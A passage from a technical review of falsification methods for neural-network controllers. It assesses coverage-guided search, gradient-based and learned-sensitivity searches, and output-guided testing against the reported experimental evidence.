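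The comparison with the input-space version was closer than the one with the two tools. Zhang and colleagues report that FalsifAI was not always better than the input-space version, and Lyu describes its performance on the six cruise controllers as close to or better than that version's. However, Zhang and colleagues conclude that, across benchmarks, all eight criteria guided the search better than input-space coverage did. They give a number of benchmarks for each kind of guidance, apparently those on which it did best. Persistent top-k has five, persistent activation and positive change have four each, and the instant criterion and instant top-k have three each. Negative change and the two monotonic criteria have two each, and input-space coverage has one.

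These counts favour activations, but they are small, and eight activation criteria have more chances to do well than one input-space method. If all nine methods had a 50% chance of success in each run, then over 30 runs input-space coverage would succeed 15 times on average, and the best of the eight criteria would succeed about 19 times by luck alone. A fair comparison would fix one criterion and its settings in advance, or test eight ways of dividing the input space. Persistent top-k seems the best criterion to fix.

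### Do new activation patterns lead to failures?

Using coverage to find failures assumes that a network is more likely to fail when its neurons behave in a new way. There is little direct evidence of this for controllers. In the valley-driving experiment by Trujillo and colleagues, higher coverage was associated with lower reward in one network and had almost no relation to reward in the other.

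This result could support using neuron coverage to find failures, although researchers usually cite it against neuron coverage because it shows that high coverage is no sign of a good controller. The car received −1 for every step short of the goal and 10 for reaching it, so a low total reward means a slow or failed attempt. A negative correlation between coverage and reward would suggest that high-coverage attempts fail more often.

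The experiment cannot support that reading either, because its plots follow coverage and reward over hundreds of episodes while the networks were learning. The weights changed along with the car's situation, whereas a falsification search keeps the network fixed and changes only the test input. Early in training, the networks also chose many actions at random. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which proposes a black-box testing method, attributes some high coverage to excessive exploration through irrelevant actions.

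Of the two networks, the one that succeeded more often in the tests after training also had higher cumulative coverage. This may be because it was tested more, since more episodes give more neurons a chance to activate. Trujillo and colleagues ran 20 tests for each successful training episode, so the more successful network went through 74,240 test episodes and the other went through 37,260.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber tested an agent that plays *Super Mario Bros.* They learned a model of the game that gives the probability of each next situation after an action, and used it to select test cases. More careful selection found more failures, but it did not necessarily produce high neuron coverage. The result leaves open whether a search that deliberately raised coverage would have found more failures.

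#### Full coverage without a single error

Plain neuron coverage can also reach its maximum after a few tests, before any error is found. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a few inputs from the training data can activate every neuron in a network at least once. They also found that a few test images could easily reach high neuron coverage on networks that recognise handwritten digits, even though the networks misclassified none of those images.

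Sun and colleagues propose stricter criteria based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. One criterion uses tests made of two inputs. Between the two inputs, one neuron must switch on or off while the others in its layer do not, and a neuron in the next layer must also switch. The cruise controller with four hidden layers of ten neurons has 300 such pairs of hidden neurons to cover, compared with 40 single neurons, so full coverage takes longer to reach.

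On ten digit-recognition networks, the tests covered between 86.7% and 100% of the pairs. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the tests exposed an adversarial example, an input that the network misclassifies although it differs only slightly from one it classifies correctly. But the program that generated the tests also kept the two inputs as close together as possible, which makes a change of label more likely to count as an error. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of coverage.

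Most time-aware criteria in FalsifAI are also stricter than plain neuron coverage, but they too can saturate early if their settings are unsuitable. A tester can check this by plotting coverage against the number of simulations. If the curve is flat after the first ten simulations, coverage will contribute almost nothing to the rest of the search.

#### Coverage as a way of ordering tests

The largest experiment tested whether inputs that activate new neurons should come first. Weiss and Tonella (*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, 2022) repeated earlier work by Feng and colleagues on classifiers. They ordered the inputs in each test set by 39 methods, 24 of which used neuron coverage, and measured how early the misclassified inputs appeared. They ran the experiment on 100 separately trained models because chance in training can affect such results.

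Their measure is the average percentage of faults detected, which is 50% on average for a random order and rises as errors move towards the front. The table gives it for two coverage methods and for DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues had proposed. Both coverage methods repeatedly pick the input that covers the most uncovered neurons, which is close to the rule in FalsifAI's outer loop. The first number in each cell is for ordinary inputs, and the second is for a set that also contains corrupted ones, such as blurred images or text with typing errors.

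| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing images | Small photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons above a threshold of 0.75 | 43.8% / 48.7% | 42.5% / 45.8% | 48.9% / 46.7% | 26.6% / 30.8% |
| Most active neuron in each layer | 49.8% / 56.0% | 50.5% / 53.7% | 50.1% / 50.6% | 51.4% / 50.0% |
| DeepGini | 98.2% / 87.8% | 86.4% / 72.4% | 70.9% / 68.9% | 73.5% / 68.9% |

The threshold method did worse than a random order on all eight test sets. The method that uses the most active neuron in each layer was close to random on most of them. DeepGini uses only the network's output, which for a classifier is a probability for each class. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. An input with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, so the most uncertain predictions come first. DeepGini took one to three seconds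 per test set, while the coverage methods in the table took between 17 and 109 seconds.

Ranking the film reviews that activate the most neurons first gave a score of 26.5%. Reversing that order would give 73.5%, the same as DeepGini's score. Activations therefore did carry information about this network's errors, but the errors tended to occur when few neurons were active, so a search for high activity would have moved away from them.

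These results do not transfer directly to controllers. A cruise controller outputs an acceleration rather than class probabilities, so DeepGini cannot rank its tests. Weiss and Tonella order a fixed list of inputs, while FalsifAI creates new inputs and then improves them through the inner loop. Still, Weiss and Tonella's experiment tests the assumption that newly activated neurons are a sign of error and offers little support for it.

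#### Diversity and errors

Neuron coverage does better as a measure of variety. *DeepTest* (2017), an early study of driving networks, reports that neuron coverage varied with the steering angle, and proposes coverage as an approximation of input and output diversity. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for language models. Of the 33 combinations of coverage criteria and models tested, coverage reflected the diversity of the inputs in 26 and the variety of categories in 30.

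Ren and colleagues found that inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless inputs made by adding noise. Most of the extra coverage from the erroneous inputs therefore came from their being new. Using coverage to guide test generation slightly increased the number of adversarial examples, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction.

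The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* covers 89 papers and lists 19 empirical studies that test such methods. In one of these, according to the survey, Yan and others (2024) built test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Coverage based on neuron outputs did not rise with the share of errors, but it did rise with the number of classes in a test set. Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately increased coverage and found that higher coverage meant fewer detected defects in most of their experiments.

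*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* reviews this literature and concludes that more structural coverage does not necessarily lead to better error detection. It recommends coverage criteria that relate to what the tester wants to find. It also describes the effect of coverage guidance as underexplored, and lists only eight test-generation studies that measured this effect separately. The conclusion about error detection rests mainly on image classifiers, but nothing in the smaller body of work on controllers contradicts it.

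### Coverage as a source of starting points

FalsifAI can work even if new activation patterns are no more dangerous than familiar ones. Classifier testers often have to use coverage as a substitute for detecting errors, because nobody has labelled the new inputs. A falsification tool can measure robustness after every simulation, so it does not need to treat coverage as evidence of failure. FalsifAI uses coverage only to choose starting points, and a poor choice wastes simulations but does not produce a false alarm.

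The choice of starting points can affect how often the search succeeds. Suppose the budget allows 20 inner loops, each with an independent 5% chance of reaching a violation. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which is about 19 successes in 30 runs. If better starting points raise the chance per loop to 8%, the overall chance rises to 81%, or about 24 successes in 30 runs.

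Diverse starting points can help even if they don't raise each loop's chance of success. If all 20 starting points lie near the same local minimum, the loops will mostly succeed or fail together, and the overall chance of success falls from 64% towards 5%. Starting points that lead to different minima make the loops more independent. This would explain how a measure that tracks variety but not errors could improve a search.

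The comparison with the input-space version supports this explanation but also weakens the case for recording neurons. If the benefit comes from variety, other ways of producing variety should help too, and coverage of the input space did come close to FalsifAI on some controllers. Activations would then matter only as far as they measure variety better. They may do so where many different test inputs cause almost the same control actions, as when a lead car far ahead changes its speed slightly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their criteria gave better guidance overall, which is consistent with such an advantage, but their results on individual controllers suggest that it is uneven.

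An experiment could measure how much of the improvement comes from the activations by running the same inner loop from random starting points, from new cells of the input space, and from inputs that raise activation coverage. Each way of choosing starting points would get the same total number of simulations. If random starting points did as well as the others, repeated restarts would be enough to explain FalsifAI's lead over Breach and S-TaLiRo.

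Coverage can also improve tests of control systems when the tester has no access to neurons. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *Signal Feature Coverage and Testing*, measured which features of a system's signals their tests had covered. On five Simulink models and ten STL requirements, this approach detected more faults than falsification or adaptive random testing, which spreads test inputs apart.

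All these measures show whether a test is new only after it has been simulated. FalsifAI can detect that braking between 10 and 15 seconds activated five more neurons, but not whether to brake earlier or harder next. For image classifiers, methods that use gradients to choose the direction of the next change have found errors more effectively than a coverage-driven method. Yan and others (2020) first reported this advantage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with further experiments, and the gradient-based methods again did better, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*.

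## Following gradients through the controller and the plant

A derivative measures how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly, so a tester can use it to choose which change to try next. For example, the derivative of robustness with respect to the lead car's acceleration at 10 seconds shows whether harder braking at that moment would bring the cruise controller closer to a violation, and how strongly. The gradient consists of the derivatives for every moment of the test input. A search lowers robustness by changing the whole signal slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

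These derivatives are harder to compute than those of an image classifier because each effect passes through both the controller and the plant at every time step.

### A loop small enough to differentiate by hand

Take a plant with a single state x and a controller with a single neuron:

> x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 × (−tanh(2x(t)) + w(t))

Here w is the external signal, and the controller's output −tanh(2x) pushes x back towards zero with a force that never exceeds 1. Two derivatives describe one time step:

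> effect of w(t) on x(t+1) = 0.1
>
> effect of x(t) on x(t+1) = 1 − 0.2 × (1 − tanh²(2x(t)))

Near x = 0, the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one is 0.8, so the controller removes a fifth of any small deviation at each step. A unit push at step 0 therefore moves x(1) by 0.1, x(2) by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and x(3) by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. Running the loop from x = 0 with w(0) = 1 gives x(3) = 0.0643, so the estimate is accurate even for a push of this size.

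At x = 2 the controller is saturated. It already pushes back with 99.9% of its maximum force, so it can hardly react to a further deviation. The second derivative is then almost exactly 1, and the same push moves x(3) by about 0.1. The disturbance's effect lasts longest here because the controller barely corrects it. A tester who looked only at the network might conclude that the disturbance hardly matters, because the controller's own gradient is close to zero.

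The effect of every push on x(3) is easiest to calculate by working backwards. λ(3) is 1, and each step back multiplies it by 0.8, so λ(2) = 0.8 and λ(1) = 0.64. The effect of w(t) on x(3) is 0.1 × λ(t+1), which is 0.1 for the last push, 0.08 for the one before and 0.064 for the first. A single backward pass gives all three numbers. Changing each value of the signal separately and simulating again would take one extra simulation per value, or 500 for a 50-second drive with a value every 0.1 seconds.

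### The method of Yaghoubi and Fainekos

Robustness itself is awkward to differentiate because of its kinks, which occur, for example, where a small change in the input shifts the lowest margin from one moment to another. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give this lack of smoothness as a reason why most falsification tools avoid derivatives. Yaghoubi and Fainekos avoid the problem by replacing robustness, for one step of the search at a time, with the distance to a fixed target:

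1. Simulate the closed loop and compute the robustness. S-TaLiRo also returns the critical time t\*, when the simulation comes closest to breaking the requirement, and the critical point z\*, the nearest state that would break it. If a condenser's pressure must stay below 87.5 and peaks at 87.3 after 33 seconds, then t\* is 33 seconds and z\* is the state at that moment with the pressure raised to 87.5.
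2. Define a quadratic cost, J = ½ ‖x(t\*) − r\*‖², which is half the squared distance between the state at the critical time and a target r\*. The target consists of z\* and, if the controller is recurrent, the values its memory already has at t\*. The memory therefore adds nothing to the cost.
3. Approximate the closed loop at a series of sample times by the linear equation dx/dt = A(t)x + B(t)w, and interpolate A and B between them. The matrix A describes how the state affects its own rate of change, through the plant and the controller together, and B describes the effect of the external signal.
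4. Calculate the co-state λ, which measures how the cost responds to a small change of state at each moment. It starts from λ(t\*) = x(t\*) − r\* and follows dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀλ backwards to time zero.
5. Change the external signal by −h × B(t)ᵀλ(t) at every moment up to t\*, and the initial state by −h × λ(0), where h is the step size. Move any value that leaves its permitted range back to the nearest limit.
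6. Simulate again. If robustness has fallen, multiply h by a constant greater than 1 and return to step 2 with the new critical time and point. If not, divide h by the constant and retry the same direction.

The search stops when robustness is negative, when the changes become too small, or after a set number of iterations. The fixed target is a valid substitute for robustness because, for any neighbouring simulation, the distance from its state at t\* to z\* is an upper bound on its robustness, so reducing the distance lowers that bound.

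Step 4 is the continuous version of multiplying by 0.8 in the small loop. The table shows the whole method applied to that loop, with the requirement x(3) ≤ 0.24, a signal between −1 and 1, and a fixed start at x = 0. The critical time is step 3 and the critical point is 0.24. The search starts with a step size of 40, which doubles after each success.

| Update | Step size | w(0) | w(1) | w(2) | Robustness |
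|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 160 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 320 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | −0.0006 |

The first update makes most of the progress. Later updates make less because the gradient of the cost shrinks as the state approaches the critical point, where robustness is zero and the cost is lowest. With a constant step size of 40, x(3) would approach 0.24 without ever passing it, so the search crosses the boundary only because the step size grows.

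This search can change the signal at every moment, so it can find signal shapes that a search over ten control points excludes. It needs only linearisations of the closed loop, not the controller's architecture or weights. MATLAB's linearisation command computes them either analytically, block by block, or by perturbing the model and measuring the response. Yaghoubi and Fainekos recommend the analytical option as faster and more accurate, but perturbation would extend the method to a black-box system.

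#### Alternating with a global search

Following the gradient leads only to a nearby local minimum, so Yaghoubi and Fainekos use a global search to choose where to start. One version samples uniformly at random until 50 samples in a row have failed to improve on the lowest robustness found, then switches to gradient steps. The other uses simulated annealing and switches after 30 failures in a row. If the gradient steps end without finding a violation, the global search resumes.

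### The steam-condenser experiment

The main test used the steam condenser whose pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5. The plant has five continuous states, and its recurrent controller has six memory states. Yaghoubi and Fainekos had trained the controller to imitate a conventional one. The steam flow could vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and each run was limited to 60 seconds of computing time.

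| | Random sampling | Simulated annealing | Random sampling with gradient steps | Simulated annealing with gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Average lowest robustness | 0.0843 | 0.0503 | −0.0018 | −0.0016 |
| Average number of simulations | 600 | 600 | 87 | 62 |

Gradient steps alone did not find a violation either. Yaghoubi and Fainekos started them from three constant steam flows, and robustness fell from 0.241, 0.206 and 0.171 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004, but never below zero. This may be partly because the cost function draws the pressure towards the limit rather than past it. The narrow range of steam flows may also have left no violation within reach of those starting points. Gradient steps did cross the limit from other starting points, supplied by random sampling and simulated annealing.

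Random sampling had to fail 50 times in a row before the first gradient step, so at least 50 of the average 87 simulations ran before the gradient was used. Switching to gradient descent after fewer failures might have found the violations sooner, but it would also have started more descents from poor positions.

Luck cannot explain a gap between 0 and 50 successes on this system. How far the result extends to other systems is much less certain, because the comparison covers only one small recurrent controller and one requirement. Yaghoubi and Fainekos also initialised the search with the same random seed in all experiments. The 50 runs were not identical, because the average numbers of simulations are fractional (87.48 and 62.26), but the experiment does not show how the results would vary with other seeds.

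In a second case study, the controller was a five-layer feedforward network and the plant had two states. Starting from a zero signal, gradient steps alone found an input that kept the output from settling within the required seven seconds. The violation was so small, with a robustness of −0.00000077, that a slightly different simulation step could remove it.

Both controllers use smooth activation functions. Many networks instead use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a linearisation can become wrong as soon as a neuron switches on or off. Yaghoubi and Fainekos suggest that results for hybrid systems could extend the method to ReLU networks.

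Larger networks cause less difficulty. The work of linearisation grows in proportion to the number of layers without memory, because MATLAB handles the model block by block. It grows faster when memory states are added, since the size of the matrices increases with the square of the number of states. Yaghoubi and Fainekos report that the method scaled well in trials with much larger controllers.

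### Simulators that compute their own derivatives

A differentiable simulator makes linearisation at sample times unnecessary. Its developers write the plant's equations in a framework such as JAX or PyTorch, which records every operation of a simulation and then applies the chain rule to each one in reverse order. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) notes that many modern simulators already offer such derivatives and calls them a largely underexploited opportunity.

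Several recent papers train controllers using gradients passed through a model of the plant. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) models a quadrotor by combining physical equations with a learned correction, and passes gradients through both to adapt the quadrotor's controller. *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (2025) does something similar for road vehicles, comparing the simulated next state with an expert driver's. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) trains controllers directly from requirements in linear temporal logic. Formulas in this logic are only true or false, so the paper replaces their yes-or-no conditions with gradual ones to make a gradient exist.

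Training uses the chain of derivatives to adjust the weights so that behaviour improves on a fixed set of situations. Falsification uses the same derivatives but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the situation to make behaviour worse.

*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) alternates between searching for conditions in which a controller fails and adjusting the controller to cope with them. Plain gradient descent tends to return a single failure, so the program samples from a probability distribution that favours conditions that are both likely to occur and harmful. Each proposed change follows the gradient of this distribution with some random noise added, and the program accepts or rejects it by a probabilistic rule. Setting the gradient to zero turns the procedure into an ordinary random walk, so comparing the two versions isolates the gradient's contribution.

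On tasks without cameras, such as coordinating search robots, flying drones in formation and scheduling a power grid, the methods that used gradients produced systems with lower failure rates than the methods that did not. The gradient is particularly useful when the search has many dimensions. In the formation task, 1,280 numbers describe the wind, and estimating the gradient by changing them one at a time would take 1,280 extra simulations. Computing the gradient automatically made each simulation take 1.1 to 2.4 times as long on these tasks.

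The advantage was less consistent when the controller used camera images, where plain gradient descent did no better than a gradient-free method. Dawson and colleagues suspect that occlusion is the cause. When one object moves in front of another, pixels change abruptly and the computed gradient becomes unreliable. The sampling method performed better because its acceptance rule can reject the large steps these gradients produce. Contact between rigid bodies causes similar abrupt changes.

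These results are weaker support than they first appear when the controller is a neural network. Only the camera tasks used neural controllers, and gradients helped less in those tasks. In the other tasks, the program adjusted planned trajectories or generator settings rather than network weights. Dawson and colleagues also measured how often the repaired systems failed, which depends on the repair as well as on the search for failures.

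### Learning the directions from trajectories

A tester can often run the closed loop but cannot differentiate it. Recorded trajectories still contain information about sensitivity, because two simulations that start close together show how a small initial difference grows or shrinks. In *NeuralExplorer*, Goyal and Duggirala (2020) train a neural network to generalise from such pairs.

Their basic quantity is the sensitivity, the difference at time t between a trajectory that starts from x₀ + v and one that starts from x₀. For falsification, they mainly use the inverse sensitivity, the change in the initial state needed to move the state at time t by v. In the small loop near x = 0, an initial deviation shrinks to 0.8³ = 0.512 of its size in three steps, so moving x(3) by 0.1 requires moving x(0) by about 0.1 ÷ 0.512 = 0.195. Where the controller is saturated, x(0) has to move by only about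 0.1.

Learning this function doesn't require backward simulation, because each pair of recorded trajectories provides training examples, with the difference at time t as the input and the difference at the start as the target output. The trained network can then guide a search. The tester picks an unsafe state and a time, uses the network to estimate how to move the initial state so that the trajectory passes closer to the unsafe state, simulates from the new initial state, and repeats.

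Goyal and Duggirala tested this on 14 systems. Two of them, a quadrotor and an underpowered car that must rock its way out of a valley, had neural controllers. After five rounds, the distance to the target for these two had fallen to between 2% and 13% of its initial value. They also show cases in which S-TaLiRo found a violation faster.

#### NExG

*NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) attributes a weakness of NeuralExplorer to errors that did not vanish for small changes. Close to the target, these errors could be larger than the correction still needed. NExG learns only the direction of the change in the initial state and sets its size separately. It also trains on closely neighbouring trajectories, whereas NeuralExplorer trained on all possible pairs.

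Two settings control the search. The scaling factor s is the fraction of the remaining distance that each predicted move should cover, and the correction period p is the number of predicted moves between simulations. If the predictions were exact, each simulation would multiply the distance to the target by 1 − sp. With s = 0.1 and p = 1, reducing the distance from 0.43 to the tolerance of 0.004 would take 45 simulations. In an experiment with these numbers, the search took 52 simulations.

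Goyal and colleagues also prove that the search converges when the learned directions are approximately right. The permitted relative error depends on how much the growth or shrinkage of an initial deviation varies from place to place. Over three steps of the small loop, a deviation may shrink to 0.512 of its size or hardly at all, so the relative error must stay below about 51%. In a chaotic system some deviations grow enormously, so the permitted relative error is correspondingly smaller. The absolute error must also be small, and it limits how close the search can get to the target.

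The main comparison of NExG with S-TaLiRo covers 20 systems with neural controllers and 250 runs of each method per system. The average final robustness was negative for 17 systems with NExG and for nine with S-TaLiRo. These averages do not show how many runs found a violation. Four of the systems were cruise controllers with between 3 and 10 hidden layers. S-TaLiRo used 145 to 150 of its 150 allowed simulations on these, and its average robustness stayed positive on all four. NExG used 9 to 34 simulations and reached a negative average on three.

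These numbers leave out the simulations that NExG needs for training. For each system, Goyal and colleagues generated 40 trajectories and ten neighbours of each, 440 simulations in total. On the cruise controllers, NExG would save that many simulations after four searches. On the first system in the comparison, where S-TaLiRo needed an average of 12 simulations and NExG needed 3, it would take 49 searches. The learned network does not depend on the requirement, so a team that tests one controller against many requirements could reuse it.

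The requirements also suit a method that aims at a chosen state. Each required the system to avoid a small box of states, such as a narrow range of positions, speeds and accelerations for both cars, during a 0.2-second window. A safe-distance rule covers a far larger set of unsafe states, and the tester would not know in advance which of them the car can reach. NExG also cannot yet change the external signal, so it could search for starting speeds and distances that lead to a violation, but not for a pattern of braking by the lead car.

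Goyal and colleagues also tried combining NExG with global search. After S-TaLiRo found no violation in 100 simulations, they passed its best attempt to NExG, whose fourth trajectory was a violation. This is a single example, and they made the transfer by hand, but the division of labour is the same as in the condenser experiment.

#### Learning a model of the whole loop

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, learn a surrogate for the entire closed loop and differentiate that. Their tool, FalConN, trains a neural network to predict the rate of change of the state, then searches for a compact formula that behaves like the network. An optimiser uses exact derivatives of the formula to find the input signal with the lowest robustness. The tool then tries this signal on the real system, so a wrong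 surrogate can waste an experiment but cannot produce a false violation. If no violation occurs, the new trajectory joins the training data and the cycle repeats.

Instead of fixing a critical time, Kötz and colleagues make robustness itself smooth. They replace the minimum of the values a₁ to aₘ by

> −(1/k) × log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ))

With k = 2, margins of 2 and 10 give almost exactly 2, while two margins of 2 give 1.65. Increasing k improves the approximation but makes the gradient change more abruptly. An advantage over using a single critical point is that every margin near the minimum influences the search direction.

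They tested FalConN on a magnet that a neural controller holds above a coil, with ten runs per requirement and at most ten experiments on the real system per run. The standard requirement is that the magnet must settle near its reference position within two seconds of straying from it. FalConN found a violation in every run, after an average of three experiments. With a wider tolerance, it again succeeded in every run, after an average of 2.4 experiments. FReaK, the only competing tool that always succeeded on this version, needed an average of 31 or 534 experiments, depending on how the competition rules restricted the signal.

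On the third requirement, FalConN found a violation in six of ten runs, after an average of 4.8 experiments. Including the four failed runs, it used about 11 experiments per violation. FReaK found a violation in every run but needed an average of 165 or 192 experiments. Kötz and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the 2024 falsification competition without rerunning the tools. The magnet also suits FalConN, which cannot yet handle abrupt switching between modes. It was the only system in the competition with several requirements and no such switching.

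### Discarding regions that cannot fail

A gradient indicates the direction in which robustness falls from one simulation. Reachability analysis bounds everything a system might do from a given set of states, so it can show that a whole set of test inputs is safe, which a gradient cannot do. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses such bounds to decide where a falsification tool should search.

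RampoNN tests controllers written as ordinary code with branches, not neural controllers. It uses neural networks in place of the plant and the robustness calculation. A program with four branches that runs ten times can follow 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of branches. RampoNN arranges these sequences in a tree and calculates the lowest and highest robustness possible for each group. It discards a group as safe if the lowest value is positive and marks it as unsafe if the highest is negative. If zero lies between the bounds, it divides the group further, and S-TaLiRo then searches the sequences that are still uncertain. Discarding one of the four initial branches removes about 262,000 sequences at once.

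Loose bounds would make this useless, because nearly every group would remain uncertain. Tsujio and colleagues therefore build their networks from Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients directly bound the output. When such a network with three layers of 128 neurons modelled a water tank, the calculated range of states was 88% larger than the range found by sampling, compared with 324% larger for a ReLU network with the same layer sizes.

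In tests on the water tank and on a car engine with a four-branch controller, RampoNN reportedly cut the time to find violations by up to 98.27%. On the engine at the longest horizon, ten steps, it was the only tool to find the violations that depended on long sequences of branches. S-TaLiRo alone ran out of time after three hours, but in this comparison it had to search every sequence of branches separately. Its usual search over the whole input space might have done better.

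Applying the idea to a neural controller would require a different way of forming groups. A controller with 40 ReLU neurons has up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations of active and inactive neurons at a single time step, so listing them like branches of a program is impractical. A tester could instead divide the range of states and calculate bounds on the controller's output for each part. The label "safe" would still depend on the plant model. RampoNN assumes a known limit on that model's error and widens its bounds accordingly, so if the real error is larger, it may discard a group that contains a violation.

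## Steering the search by the controller's outputs

A tester can record a controller's outputs without computing derivatives or reading hidden neurons. The information they provide depends on the kind of controller. The cruise controller outputs one number, the acceleration. A network that picks from a short list of actions first computes a score for each, and the scores show how close it was to picking a different action. Methods that use outputs range from testing the network without a plant to searching the closed loop for drives in which the outputs suggest low confidence.

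### Testing the network alone

Das, Mohalik and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, look for a single input that makes a network's outputs break a stated property. The property gives a permitted range for each input and a condition on the outputs, such as "output A is smaller than output B". Their program turns this condition into a goal, here to make A as large as possible, and works in rounds:

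1. Draw random inputs from the current ranges and run the network on each. If one breaks the property, report it and stop.
2. Sort the inputs by how well they meet the goal, keep the best few and reject the rest.
3. Pick one of the best inputs and one input variable at random. For each rejected input, move a limit of that variable's range to a random point between the two inputs' values, which cuts the rejected input off.
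4. Go back to step 1 with the narrower range.

In a small example, a network has one input between 4 and 6 and another between 1 and 5, and its output must stay below 15. The random inputs (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4) give outputs of 8, 14 and 13. Since (6, 4) gives the highest output, the program raises the lower limit of the first input to 5 and then to 6, so only the second input can still vary. The input (6, 5) then gives 16, which violates the requirement.

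This works with any activation function because it needs no gradient. But the ranges only shrink, so an unlucky cut can exclude every violation from the search. The program therefore restarts with new random numbers when a run fails, until 60 seconds have passed. If it finds no violation by then, the network may still be unsafe.

Das and colleagues tested ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the lowest-scoring option becomes the advice. Property 2, one of ten, requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and slow.

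NNENUM, a verification tool that can also prove a network safe, showed that 43 of the 45 networks break this property. The sampling program found a violation in all 43, and it agreed with NNENUM on the other properties too. It was usually faster than the verifiers. On one network it took 0.5 seconds, compared with 50 for NNENUM and 6 for Neurify, another verification tool. In a few cases a verifier was faster, most clearly on property 8, where NNENUM took 0.1 seconds and the sampling program took 5.

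These times give little evidence about whether narrowing the ranges helps. Each round draws 150 inputs, and in 25 of the 43 cases with reported times the program needed fewer than 150 on average, so many runs ended before any narrowing. A single random input was enough in six of these cases. Narrowing may matter in the cases that took thousands of inputs, but Das and colleagues did not compare it with plain random sampling. They also left out the cases in which the program succeeded in 90 or fewer of 100 runs.

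A network can violate a property on its own without causing a violation in the closed loop. A network that breaks property 2 advises a turn although the other aircraft is about 17 kilometres away. If it gives better advice a moment later, the turn was unnecessary but did not bring the aircraft close to colliding. The input that triggers the bad advice may also never occur, because the network's earlier advice would have steered the aircraft somewhere else. The closed loop can also violate a property when the network alone does not, if small errors in the commands add up over several seconds.

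### Simulating only the errors that could matter

One way to connect the two levels is to first find the situations where a network's mistake could affect the plant. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) does this for an automatic emergency brake. The network is an image classifier that detects whether a car is ahead, and a conventional program decides when to brake. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, so the brake relies on the classifier only at greater distances. A test input consists of the car's initial speed, its initial distance from a stationary car, and the camera picture.

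Searching all possible pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels is hopeless. Dreossi and colleagues therefore begin without any pictures:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and use Breach to find the speeds and distances at which the car avoids a crash.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in step 1 but unsafe in step 2. They call these the region of uncertainty.
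4. Test the real classifier, by itself, on pictures that belong to this region.
5. Simulate the whole system with the pictures it gets wrong.

For step 4 they varied the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of a road scene. They tried 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between them to map where the classifier fails. AlexNet, a widely used classifier, tended to recognise a car in either lane but miss one in the middle of the road.

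Only some of these errors caused crashes. At 25 miles per hour, missing the car from 40 metres caused a crash, with a robustness of −24.60, but missing it from 45 metres did not, with a robustness of 7.67. At 27 miles per hour, missing it from 45 metres did cause a crash, with a robustness of −23.86. Dreossi and colleagues then moved the other car sideways in this last picture so that AlexNet should recognise it, changing nothing else. The robustness rose to 9.09, which is good evidence that the misclassification caused the crash. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the radar covers that distance.

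The region of uncertainty is reliable only if the two extremes that define it are the best and worst cases. A classifier that is always wrong may not be the worst case, since in some systems an intermittent error may do more harm than a constant one. Both case studies are demonstrations and do not measure how many simulations the method saves compared with a black-box search.

The idea is harder to apply to a neural controller. Nobody can label a single acceleration command as right or wrong, so there is no obvious "always right" version. A tester could use the conventional controller that the network imitates as one extreme and full acceleration as the other. But a car that always accelerates will crash from almost any starting point, so nearly every drive would fall into the region of uncertainty. A controller decides everything the car does, whereas the method saves work for the emergency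 brake because the classifier has limited influence.

### Grouping situations by the values of actions

Many reinforcement-learning agents choose from a fixed list of actions. For each action, the network estimates the total reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action. This estimate is called an action value, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) uses these values to guide a search tool called STARLA.

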